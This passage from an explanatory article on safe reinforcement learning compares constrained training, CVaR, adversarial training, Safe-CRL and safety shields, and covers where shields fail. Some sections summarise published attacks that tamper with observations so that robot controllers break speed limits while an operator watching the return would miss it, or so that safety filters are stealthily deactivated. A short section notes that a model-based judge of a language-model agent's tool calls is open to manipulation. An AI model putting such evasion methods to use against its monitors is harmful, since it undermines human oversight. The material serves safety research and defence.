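Kim and colleagues compared constrained training directly with a shield on a navigation task. They trained 50 agents with PPO-Lagrangian and kept the best five, which collided in 5% to 9% of test runs. Their two fully trained ordinary PPO agents collided in about 3%. With the shield, the ordinary agents had no collisions and succeeded at least as often as the constrained agents. By these figures, constrained training was slightly worse than ordinary PPO, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a marginal improvement. The collision rates varied a lot between runs, so the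 difference between the two kinds of training may be due to chance. The shield's advantage over constrained training is more convincing, because all five constrained agents had collisions.

### The worst one per cent

A risk-averse objective gives extra weight to bad episodes. The most common one, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average return of the worst episodes. At a level of 1%, training optimizes only the average return of the worst 1% of episodes.

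Suppose the designer of the delivery robot sets the penalty for a fall at 1,000, which was too small to make the long route optimal under the ordinary average. Out of 10,000 trips on the short route, the worst 100 include one fall on average, and the other 99 earn 10 each. The CVaR is therefore

(99 × 10 − 1,000)/100 = −0.1.

Every trip on the long route earns 9, so its CVaR is 9 and the robot now prefers it. For a return *R* and a level α, the general definition is

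CVaR_α(*R*) = max over *c* of {*c* − E[max(0, *c* − *R*)]/α}.

The best *c* is the cut-off between the worst fraction α of episodes and the rest. In the example, this cut-off is 10, and the formula again gives −0.1.

At a level of 1%, a fall counts as if it were 100 times as likely, so the penalty has to exceed only 90 instead of 9,990. But if the robot falls once in a million trips, the penalty must again exceed 9,990. The designer still needs some idea of how rare the failure is to choose the penalty and the level. The agent may also still accept a fall if the other episodes in the tail improve enough.

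Estimating the tail takes a lot of data, because only one episode in 100 belongs to the worst 1%. A robot that makes 10,000 trips on the short route gets 100 trips in that tail, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is a fall. In that case, the estimated CVaR is 10, and the short route looks better than the long one. The robot would need about 49,000 trips, with about five falls, to reduce the standard error to half the true difference between the routes. Training also changes the policy, so old episodes gradually become less representative of the current tail.

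### Training against disturbances

In adversarial training, a second program disturbs the agent while it learns. It may alter the agent's observations, push the robot, or change properties of the simulator such as friction. If Δ is the set of disturbances the adversary may use, the objective is

maximise over π the minimum over δ in Δ of J_R(π, δ).

A milder form, called domain randomisation, draws the disturbances at random, so the agent learns to do well on average across many versions of the simulator rather than in the worst one.

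Suppose the braking robot trains against an adversary that can make it slide one extra cell on every move. If training succeeds, the robot learns to brake from speed 3 while it still has six cells left, although four would be enough on a dry floor. If the real floor makes it slide two extra cells per move, braking with six cells left takes it to two cells from the wall at speed 2, and it crashes on the next move.

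A shield built for one-cell slips would also fail if the agent slipped farther. But when slips stay within one cell, the shield covers every sequence of them, while the policy was trained on only some sequences and may choose badly in the others.

KataGo still lost to a new adversary after nine rounds of adversarial training, and the driving agents that coped with mild changes of weather failed on new roads. Kim and colleagues argue more generally that the guarantees of adversarial, constrained and reward-based training are typically empirical, and that the benefits hold only on average.

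### Learning from one bit

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Safe-CRL, which achieved one of the strongest recent results for training alone. The agent's task is to reach a given position and stay there. It learns only from whether an episode ended in failure, without a cost function or a model of possible disturbances.

Safe-CRL extends contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states in other episodes. An action gets a high score for a goal if similar actions have led there. To create training examples, the program picks a later state from the same episode and treats it as a goal the agent reached. It picks the state *h* steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(*h*−1), so nearer states are more likely to be picked.

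A failure cuts this series short. If the robot falls after ten usable steps and γ is 0.99, those steps account for 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of the total probability. The older method, Scaling-CRL, rescales this to 100%. A dash to the goal that ends in a fall then counts as much as a safe arrival. Early in training, when the robot falls constantly, most of the examples come from episodes that end in a fall.

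Li and colleagues make two corrections. First, they weight each training example by the share of the probability that came before the failure, which is 0.096 in this case. Second, they train a small network to estimate *Z*, the probability that the agent will still be running at a randomly chosen later step, and add log *Z* to the action's score. This lowers the score by about 2.3 when *Z* is 0.096 and by almost nothing when *Z* is near 1. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the corrected scores rank actions by their true value for reaching the goal. The second correction produces most of the improvement. In one humanoid task, it raised the average survival time from 114 to 397 steps by itself, while the first raised it only to 146.

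With Safe-CRL, the robots survived longer and spent more time at the goal in all 12 simulated tasks tested. Episodes were limited to 1,000 steps. The table shows five of the tasks. "Ant" is a four-legged robot, and goal coverage is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at least once.

| Task | Survival, Scaling-CRL | Survival, Safe-CRL | Goal coverage, Scaling-CRL | Goal coverage, Safe-CRL | Minimum failure rate, Safe-CRL |
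|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, open ground | 422 | 911 | 87% | 81% | 9% |
| Ant, large maze | 300 | 768 | 62% | 52% | 23% |
| Humanoid, large course with pitfalls | 112 | 647 | 31% | 67% | 35% |
| Point robot among obstacles | 555 | 632 | 82% | 83% | 37% |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 130 | 374 | 6% | 32% | 63% |

The last column follows from the survival times. An episode ends early only if the robot fails, and a failure can shorten it by at most 1,000 steps. In the best of the 12 tasks, robots survived 911 steps on average, so at least 8.9% of episodes ended in failure. The true rates are higher if some robots failed late.

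These failure rates don't carry over directly to other robots, because Li and colleagues made the ground slippery and weakened the humanoid's motors to provoke falls. The comparison with Scaling-CRL is fair because both methods were tested under the same conditions, but Scaling-CRL wasn't designed for safety, and the tests included no constrained agent or shield. In five tasks Safe-CRL reached the goal in fewer episodes than before, so some of the gain in survival came with missed goals. Safe-CRL also learns only from failures that end the episode, and the robot has to fail this way many times.

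Even so, the robots learned behaviour that would be hard to specify by hand. A humanoid turned its body to avoid nearby pits and recovered from near-falls, and a simple wheeled robot braked and took an S-shaped path between moving obstacles. The extra network added only 2.8% to the training time.

### A shield that looks ahead in a learned model

Approximate model-based shielding combines learning with a check on each action. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applies it to Safety Gym, using camera images. The agent learns a world model from experience and uses it to train two policies, a task policy that maximises reward and a backup policy that minimises cost.

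At each step, the shield uses the world model to simulate several futures under the task policy. If the share of futures with a violation is too high, the backup policy chooses the action instead. Nobody has to write down the dynamics, but the agent must receive a signal from the environment when a violation has happened.

The method has a probabilistic guarantee. To estimate the probability of a violation to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, the shield needs

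*m* ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

simulated futures, provided that the world model's predictions are close enough to the truth in every state. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 740 futures. For rare failures ε has to be much smaller, and with ε = 0.001 the number rises to about 7.4 million for a single decision. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the condition on the world model is strong and may hold only once the agent has explored enough.

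The table compares the simplest version of the shield with a constrained agent that used the same kind of world model and an augmented Lagrangian, a refinement of the multiplier method. Violations are totals over all of training.

| Task | Violations, shield | Violations, constrained | Return, shield | Return, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
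| Point robot, harder course | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield cut violations by 43% to 63%, but the agents earned less reward in the time available. On the easier course, shielded agents still averaged about one violation every 107 frames. The violation totals include early training, when the world model and backup policy were still learning, so they don't show how safe the agents were after training.

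In Goodall and Belardinelli's first attempts, the returns varied widely between episodes. They suspect that the task policy kept steering towards the hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so they also penalised the task policy for expected cost. This simple penalty became unstable in a training run ten times as long, but two more elaborate versions remained stable and ended with returns close to those of the constrained agent.

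### Shields with a correct model

When a correct safety model is available, the results are much clearer. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds of shield on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. Action masking is a pre-shield. The two post-shields are action replacement, which substitutes a random safe action for an unsafe one, and action projection, which substitutes the closest safe action.

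All three used the same precomputed set of safe states, and the researchers trained each with five algorithm configurations and ten random seeds. None of the shielded agents left the safe set during or after training. The unshielded agents still violated the safety rules after their learning had levelled off.

On the quadrotor, replacement, the simplest of the three methods, earned the most reward on average and intervened least. Its random safe actions make the agent explore the whole range of safe options, whereas projection keeps sending it to the edge of that range. Masking may have done worse because of how Krasowski and colleagues adapted it to continuous actions. Their version allows only a box of safe actions centred on the middle of the full range, so it can exclude many other safe actions.

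When each intervention carried a penalty, the agents with replacement or projection earned more reward than the average unshielded agent, so the guarantee did not reduce performance in this task. But the quadrotor has only six state variables, and the researchers' computation becomes too demanding for systems with many more. The benchmark also compared the shielded agents with ordinarily trained agents, not with constrained ones.

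### What each method requires

| Method | What it needs to know | When it acts | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | When harm has happened, and how much is acceptable on average | Training | Average cost within the limit, if training succeeds | Accidents in training, often lower reward |
| CVaR | How bad each outcome is, and which share of episodes to count | Training | Nothing about any single episode | Very many samples |
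| Adversarial training | What can be disturbed, and by how much | Training | Nothing beyond what tests show | More training, caution in normal conditions |
| Safe-CRL | When the agent has failed | Training | Nothing about the failure rate | Many failures in training, sometimes fewer goals reached |
| Approximate model-based shielding | When a violation has happened | Every step | A limit on near-term risk, if the learned model is accurate | Violations while it learns, simulation at every step |
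| Shield with a safety model | The specification and the dynamics that affect it | Every step | No violation, or a limited risk of one, if the model is correct | Building the model, blocking some harmless actions |

The first four methods change the policy and the last two check its actions, so engineers can use both kinds together. Kim and colleagues regard their shield as complementary to safer training for this reason. Training makes the policy propose fewer dangerous actions, so the shield interrupts the task less often, as the intervention penalty did for the quadrotor. The shield blocks mistakes that training seldom encounters. Training can also cover hazards that the specification omits. For example, a shield might guarantee that a delivery robot never hits anyone, while training with a separate cost function teaches it not to startle people by passing too close.

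Combining a shield with safer training makes sense only if someone can build the shield. Its designer has to predict which actions lead to a failure, whereas training needs only a signal after the failure. A simulator can easily detect that a humanoid has fallen, but nobody has a simple formula for all the postures from which it can still recover. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe methods don't apply where no safety model is available. They see a role for learned safety where unsafe actions don't cause major damage.

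Training alone is therefore a reasonable choice for a game, a simulator or a small robot on a padded floor. Engineers can also use it to prepare a more dangerous robot in simulation, if the simulator reproduces the robot's failures well. When failures are hard to detect automatically, people have to label them, which takes a lot of time if the failures are rare. If the robot will work near people, engineers also have to measure how often the trained policy still fails, and a failure rate like the 9% in Safe-CRL's best task would be too high.

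## When does a shielded agent still fail?

A shield can fail because its probability estimates are wrong or because it runs out of permitted actions. More ordinary causes of failure include a specification that omits a harm, a robot that does not move as the safety model predicts, and sensors that report the wrong state.

### Harms the specification leaves out

A shielded agent can still break rules that its shield doesn't enforce. For example, a delivery robot shielded only against collisions can still park in front of a fire exit. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of failure on simulated quadrotors, which had to respect limits on position, speed, angle and turning rate. When the quadrotors had to follow a three-dimensional path, the shield enforced only the minimum altitude. The trained agents never went below it,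 but they broke other limits in 12.6% of time steps, about as often as agents without a shield (12.2%). Agents trained with a penalty for breaking any limit broke none of them.

Constrained training can cover such gaps if its cost includes the missing limits. Neither method helps with a harm that nobody thought of.

### When the robot doesn't move as predicted

In the earlier braking example, the shield let the robot drive towards a wall at 2 metres per second until it was 1.1 metres away, because the robot could stop within a metre. If worn brakes slow the robot at only 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 2, it needs 1.25 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.7 metres per second.

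A small error in the shield's model can make a shielded agent fail if the robot has little force in reserve. When Kushwaha and Biron made the quadrotor 5% heavier, the shielded agents fell below the minimum altitude in every episode of both three-dimensional tasks. The motors could raise thrust only 10% above what hovering required, so the extra weight used up half the reserve. Replacing the shield's learned model with the simulator's equations made no difference, because those equations still used the original weight. The shielded agents did worse than agents trained with a penalty and no shield, which fell below the minimum in 65% and 73% of episodes.

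A shield with more safety margin can tolerate larger errors. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test on 16 obstacle layouts in which the real friction was lower than the models assumed. When friction was 15% lower, the planner was unsafe on three layouts without the safety filter and on none with it. When friction was 30% lower, the planner was unsafe on seven layouts without the filter and on one with it.

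Models learned from data can also be wrong in ways that ordinary validation misses. Kushwaha and Biron gave their shield a safety margin meant to cover 95% of the model's errors. The margin achieved this on flights by the policy that had collected the data, but it covered as little as 3% of errors for some newly trained policies. The original policy had added very little random variation to its commands, so each motor's effect could not be distinguished in the data from the policy's usual pattern of commands. For one of the four motors, the model predicted an effect in the wrong direction. Collecting data with much more random variation raised typical coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%.

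Another option is to update the model while the robot is running. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that infers changes in friction or gravity from recent movements and adjusts the shield accordingly. The paper's proof concerns the average rate of cost, so it doesn't rule out a violation at any particular step.

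### Seeing the wrong state

Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the vision system classifies a person as a shadow, the shield allows the agent to take a path that hits the person.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield that allows for perception errors. In one of their simulated tasks, an aircraft has to follow the centreline of a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position and heading from camera images. They know how the aircraft moves, and they use labelled images to estimate how often the network confuses one state with another, with a confidence interval for each error rate. The shield then tracks every probability distribution over the aircraft's state that fits these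 intervals and the observations so far. It permits an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability under all of these distributions.

The table compares this shield with two simpler ones, each at the setting that gave the fewest failures. "Stuck" means that the shield blocked every action.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed / stuck | Grid with obstacles: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate of each error rate | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52% |
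| Confidence intervals | 25.5% / 21.5% | 6% / 80% |
| Carr and colleagues' shield, which ignores probabilities | Blocked almost every run | About 1–2% / 98–99% |

The intervals prevented some failures, but a quarter of the taxiing runs still failed. The formal guarantee is also weak over many steps, because the probabilities for each step multiply. If each action is safe with probability 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The guarantee also holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. If all the labelled images came from clear days, the intervals may be wrong in fog.

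*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) has the network output a set of possible states instead of a single one. In a separate comparison by Scarbro and Mangal, that method failed less often than the interval shield (12.5% against 32%) but got stuck far more often (85.5% against 46%). Getting stuck can also be unsafe, because an aircraft that stops on a runway may block the next one to land.

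### Tampered observations

An attacker can alter what the policy observes, what the shield observes, or both. There is good evidence that attacks on the policy alone work, even when the policy has learned to respect safety limits. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) found that the optimal policies for many constrained tasks become unsafe under small, carefully chosen changes to their observations.

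More recent attacks need very little information. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker has only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a similar environment to practise in. The attacker uses these to train a stand-in policy, a model of how the system moves, and a function that scores how much a state differs from the safe recordings. At each step, a program searches for a small change to the observation that would make the stand-in policy move towards a high-scoring state, then feeds the altered observation to the real policy.

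In a driving simulator, the attack raised the average number of steps above the speed limit from 0.01 to about 12 per episode, while the return fell only from 257 to 247. An operator who monitored only the return would probably have missed it. The attack also made a small real robot leave the track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all five runs with random changes of the same size. The researchers altered the data inside the robot's perception software rather than trying to fool the camera.

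The robot's policy came from constrained training, so these results don't show that a shield would have failed. A speed limiter with its own intact speed sensor could have prevented the speeding whatever the policy observed, but not if the attacker could also tamper with that sensor. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) describes an attack that makes the system appear to be well inside its safe region. For example, a robot one metre from a wall might appear to be two metres away, so the shield lets it keep its speed. That attack required knowledge of the system's dynamics and the shield's safe region. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) removed this requirement by having the attacker learn enough from the inputs and outputs of the program that estimates the state. In the paper's example, an inverted pendulum left its safe region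 despite the shield.

A shield can resist such attacks if the designer can limit how much an attacker may change. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) use neural network verification to calculate every state an aircraft could be in, given the image it receives and the largest allowed change to each pixel. Their filter blocks an action if it would be unsafe from any of these states. Their proof of safety doesn't cover larger changes. In a simulated taxiing test, an attack within the limit drove the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but not with it.

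### When the intervention comes too late or does harm

Shields usually assume that a correction takes effect immediately. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests on two pole-balancing tasks, shielded agents never broke the limits when there was no delay. Delaying every action by one step made them break the limits in 93% of episodes on one task and 100% on the other.

A shield that intervenes in time can also cause an accident. Suppose two cars are driving at 25 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the front car's shield detects an obstacle. It brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 39 metres. The driver behind reacts after one second and brakes just as hard. Both cars need the same distance to brake, but the rear car first travels 25 metres at full speed, which is more than the gap between them, so it hits the front car at a relative speed of 8 metres per second. The shield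 satisfied its rule never to hit anything ahead, but if the obstacle was only a plastic bag, there would have been no crash without the intervention.

The designer can add the car behind to the safety model, but then the rule against hitting an obstacle ahead may conflict with the rule against being hit from behind. With a real obstacle ahead and another car close behind, every action may lead to a collision. The shield would have to make the car slow down earlier, or leave more room in front, so that it never has to brake so hard.

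### Why a shield can't make something good happen

Computer scientists call a goal such as "the drone eventually delivers the package" a liveness property. Such a goal is never violated at a definite moment, so there is no clear point at which a shield has to act. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield may take over too early, because the agent might have succeeded later without help.

A shield can still keep success possible, for example by stopping the drone from draining its battery too far from the destination. Under some assumptions this is enough for the drone to arrive eventually, such as when the agent keeps taking occasional random actions and so eventually tries every permitted one. But a trained policy that no longer explores may hover until the battery runs low, return to charge and start again, without ever reaching the destination.

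A deadline turns the goal into a safety property, but the shield must then be able to meet the deadline whatever the environment does. A robot can't guarantee delivery within 30 minutes if somebody might block the only doorway for an hour. Koenighofer and colleagues mention another approach, which assigns penalties to violations and interventions and weighs them against each other. This can make the shield act eventually, but the designer has to choose the penalties.

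### Several agents with separate shields

Suppose two robots approach a crossing with room for one. Each has its own shield, which tracks the other robot's position but has no information about its next move. If both shields are designed to assume that the other robot will wait, both let their robots enter and the robots collide. If both are designed to assume that the other robot might enter, neither lets its robot enter, and the robots can wait indefinitely.

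When two robots' paths cross, a central shield that receives both proposed actions can let one robot go first. Without a central shield, the robots need a shared rule, such as giving way to the right. This can fail too, because four robots that arrive from four directions at once will each wait for the one on their right. The rule also doesn't protect against a person or another company's robot that doesn't follow it.

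Koenighofer and colleagues write that most verification problems are undecidable in a distributed setting, so no algorithm can solve every case. Researchers have still built central and separate shields for particular systems. Separate shields need explicit assumptions about one another and a proof that these assumptions can all hold at the same time.

### Flight tests

The most demanding tests outside the laboratory have been on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave it a monitor that repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and checks how close this would come to breaking a limit. The pilot's commands pass through unchanged when the margin is large. As the margin shrinks, the monitor gradually blends the commands with the backup manoeuvre, and it can take over completely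 once no margin is left.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the monitor kept the jet within its g-force, altitude and location limits, even when the pilot tried to break them. This is good evidence that the method can work on a real aircraft with real delays, but the monitor supervised a human pilot, not a learned policy. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a related monitor with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the same jet.

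Learned controllers have also flown the real X-62A, including in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They practised defensive manoeuvres first, then attacks in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that two pilots in the cockpit monitored the system and never had to take over. Breaking Defense (2024) mentions additional fail-safes and cites a video in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, says the jet never violated human norms for safe flight.

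The pilots' record doesn't show how often software corrected the learned controller before a pilot would have needed to act. That number would be the best measure of what the safeguards contributed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the programme's officials also declined to say who won the first dogfights because the outcome was classified.

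Human pilots add another layer of protection in flight tests. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network flies an aircraft that follows another. A runtime monitor prevents collisions, and a safety pilot can take control at any time.

Smaller experiments have tested shielded learned controllers on real hardware. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew quadrotors in a cage to imitate one spacecraft inspecting another. One shield used spacecraft dynamics to keep the simulated craft from colliding. Another used quadrotor dynamics to keep the real machines away from the walls and each other, which the spacecraft model couldn't do. A motion-capture system supplied the quadrotors' positions, so the experiment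 didn't test the shields with the errors of an onboard camera.

### Standards for robots near people

A safety standard for industrial robots already describes a very similar function. Thumm and Althoff require the arm to stop before anyone touches it, a rule they based on the requirements for "speed and separation monitoring" in a 2021 draft of ISO 10218-1. They took their assumed top speed for people from another standard, ISO 13855.

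A standard gives designers a common specification and assumptions, but those assumptions can still be false in a particular factory, for example if somebody runs faster than the standard allows for. Thumm and Althoff tested their learned controller only in simulation, so their results show how a shield could follow the standard but not how such robots perform at work.

### Agents that act through software

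A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, for example to send an email or delete a file. A program can check each call before it runs, as a post-shield does, and enforce rules such as "delete nothing outside this folder" or "pay no more than $100 a day". These rules hold regardless of why the model makes the call, provided it has no other route to the same files or money. But many harms depend on what a message says or what people do with it. An email to a permitted address can reveal a trade secret or give dangerous medical advice, and no list of addresses can prevent that. Nobody has a safety model of how the recipient will respond, either. A second language model can judge the text, but it may be wrong or open to manipulation, so it is more like a learned failure alarm than a shield with a proof.

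### Can designers check the assumptions?

Shield designers can reply that these failures come from written assumptions, which engineers can check. A robot can measure its deceleration every time it brakes and slow down if the brakes are weaker than assumed. An unshielded policy may depend on the brakes just as much, but nobody can tell from its weights how much brake wear it tolerates.

Several of the methods include such checks. In *GUARDIAN*, engineers can check one of the proof's two assumptions before deployment and the other while the system is running. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* proposes a detector for the attack it describes. Before training, Kushwaha and Biron divide the amount the motors can change the safety margin in one step by the size of the model's likely errors. This ratio was 0.91 in the navigation task where their shield later failed and 1.38 in the one where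 it worked.

Kushwaha and Biron also test the complete system on new episodes, which requires no assumption about the model. If at most eight of 300 episodes are unsafe, they can certify with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is no more than 5%. Of 120 policies trained without a shield, 78 passed tests of this kind on their own and 114 passed with a shield added.

A 5% failure rate is far too high for a robot that could kill someone. Certifying a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes without a failure. For rarer failures, engineers have to rely on the proof and monitor its assumptions. Monitoring can detect worn brakes or a heavier load, but not a harm that the designer left out of the specification.
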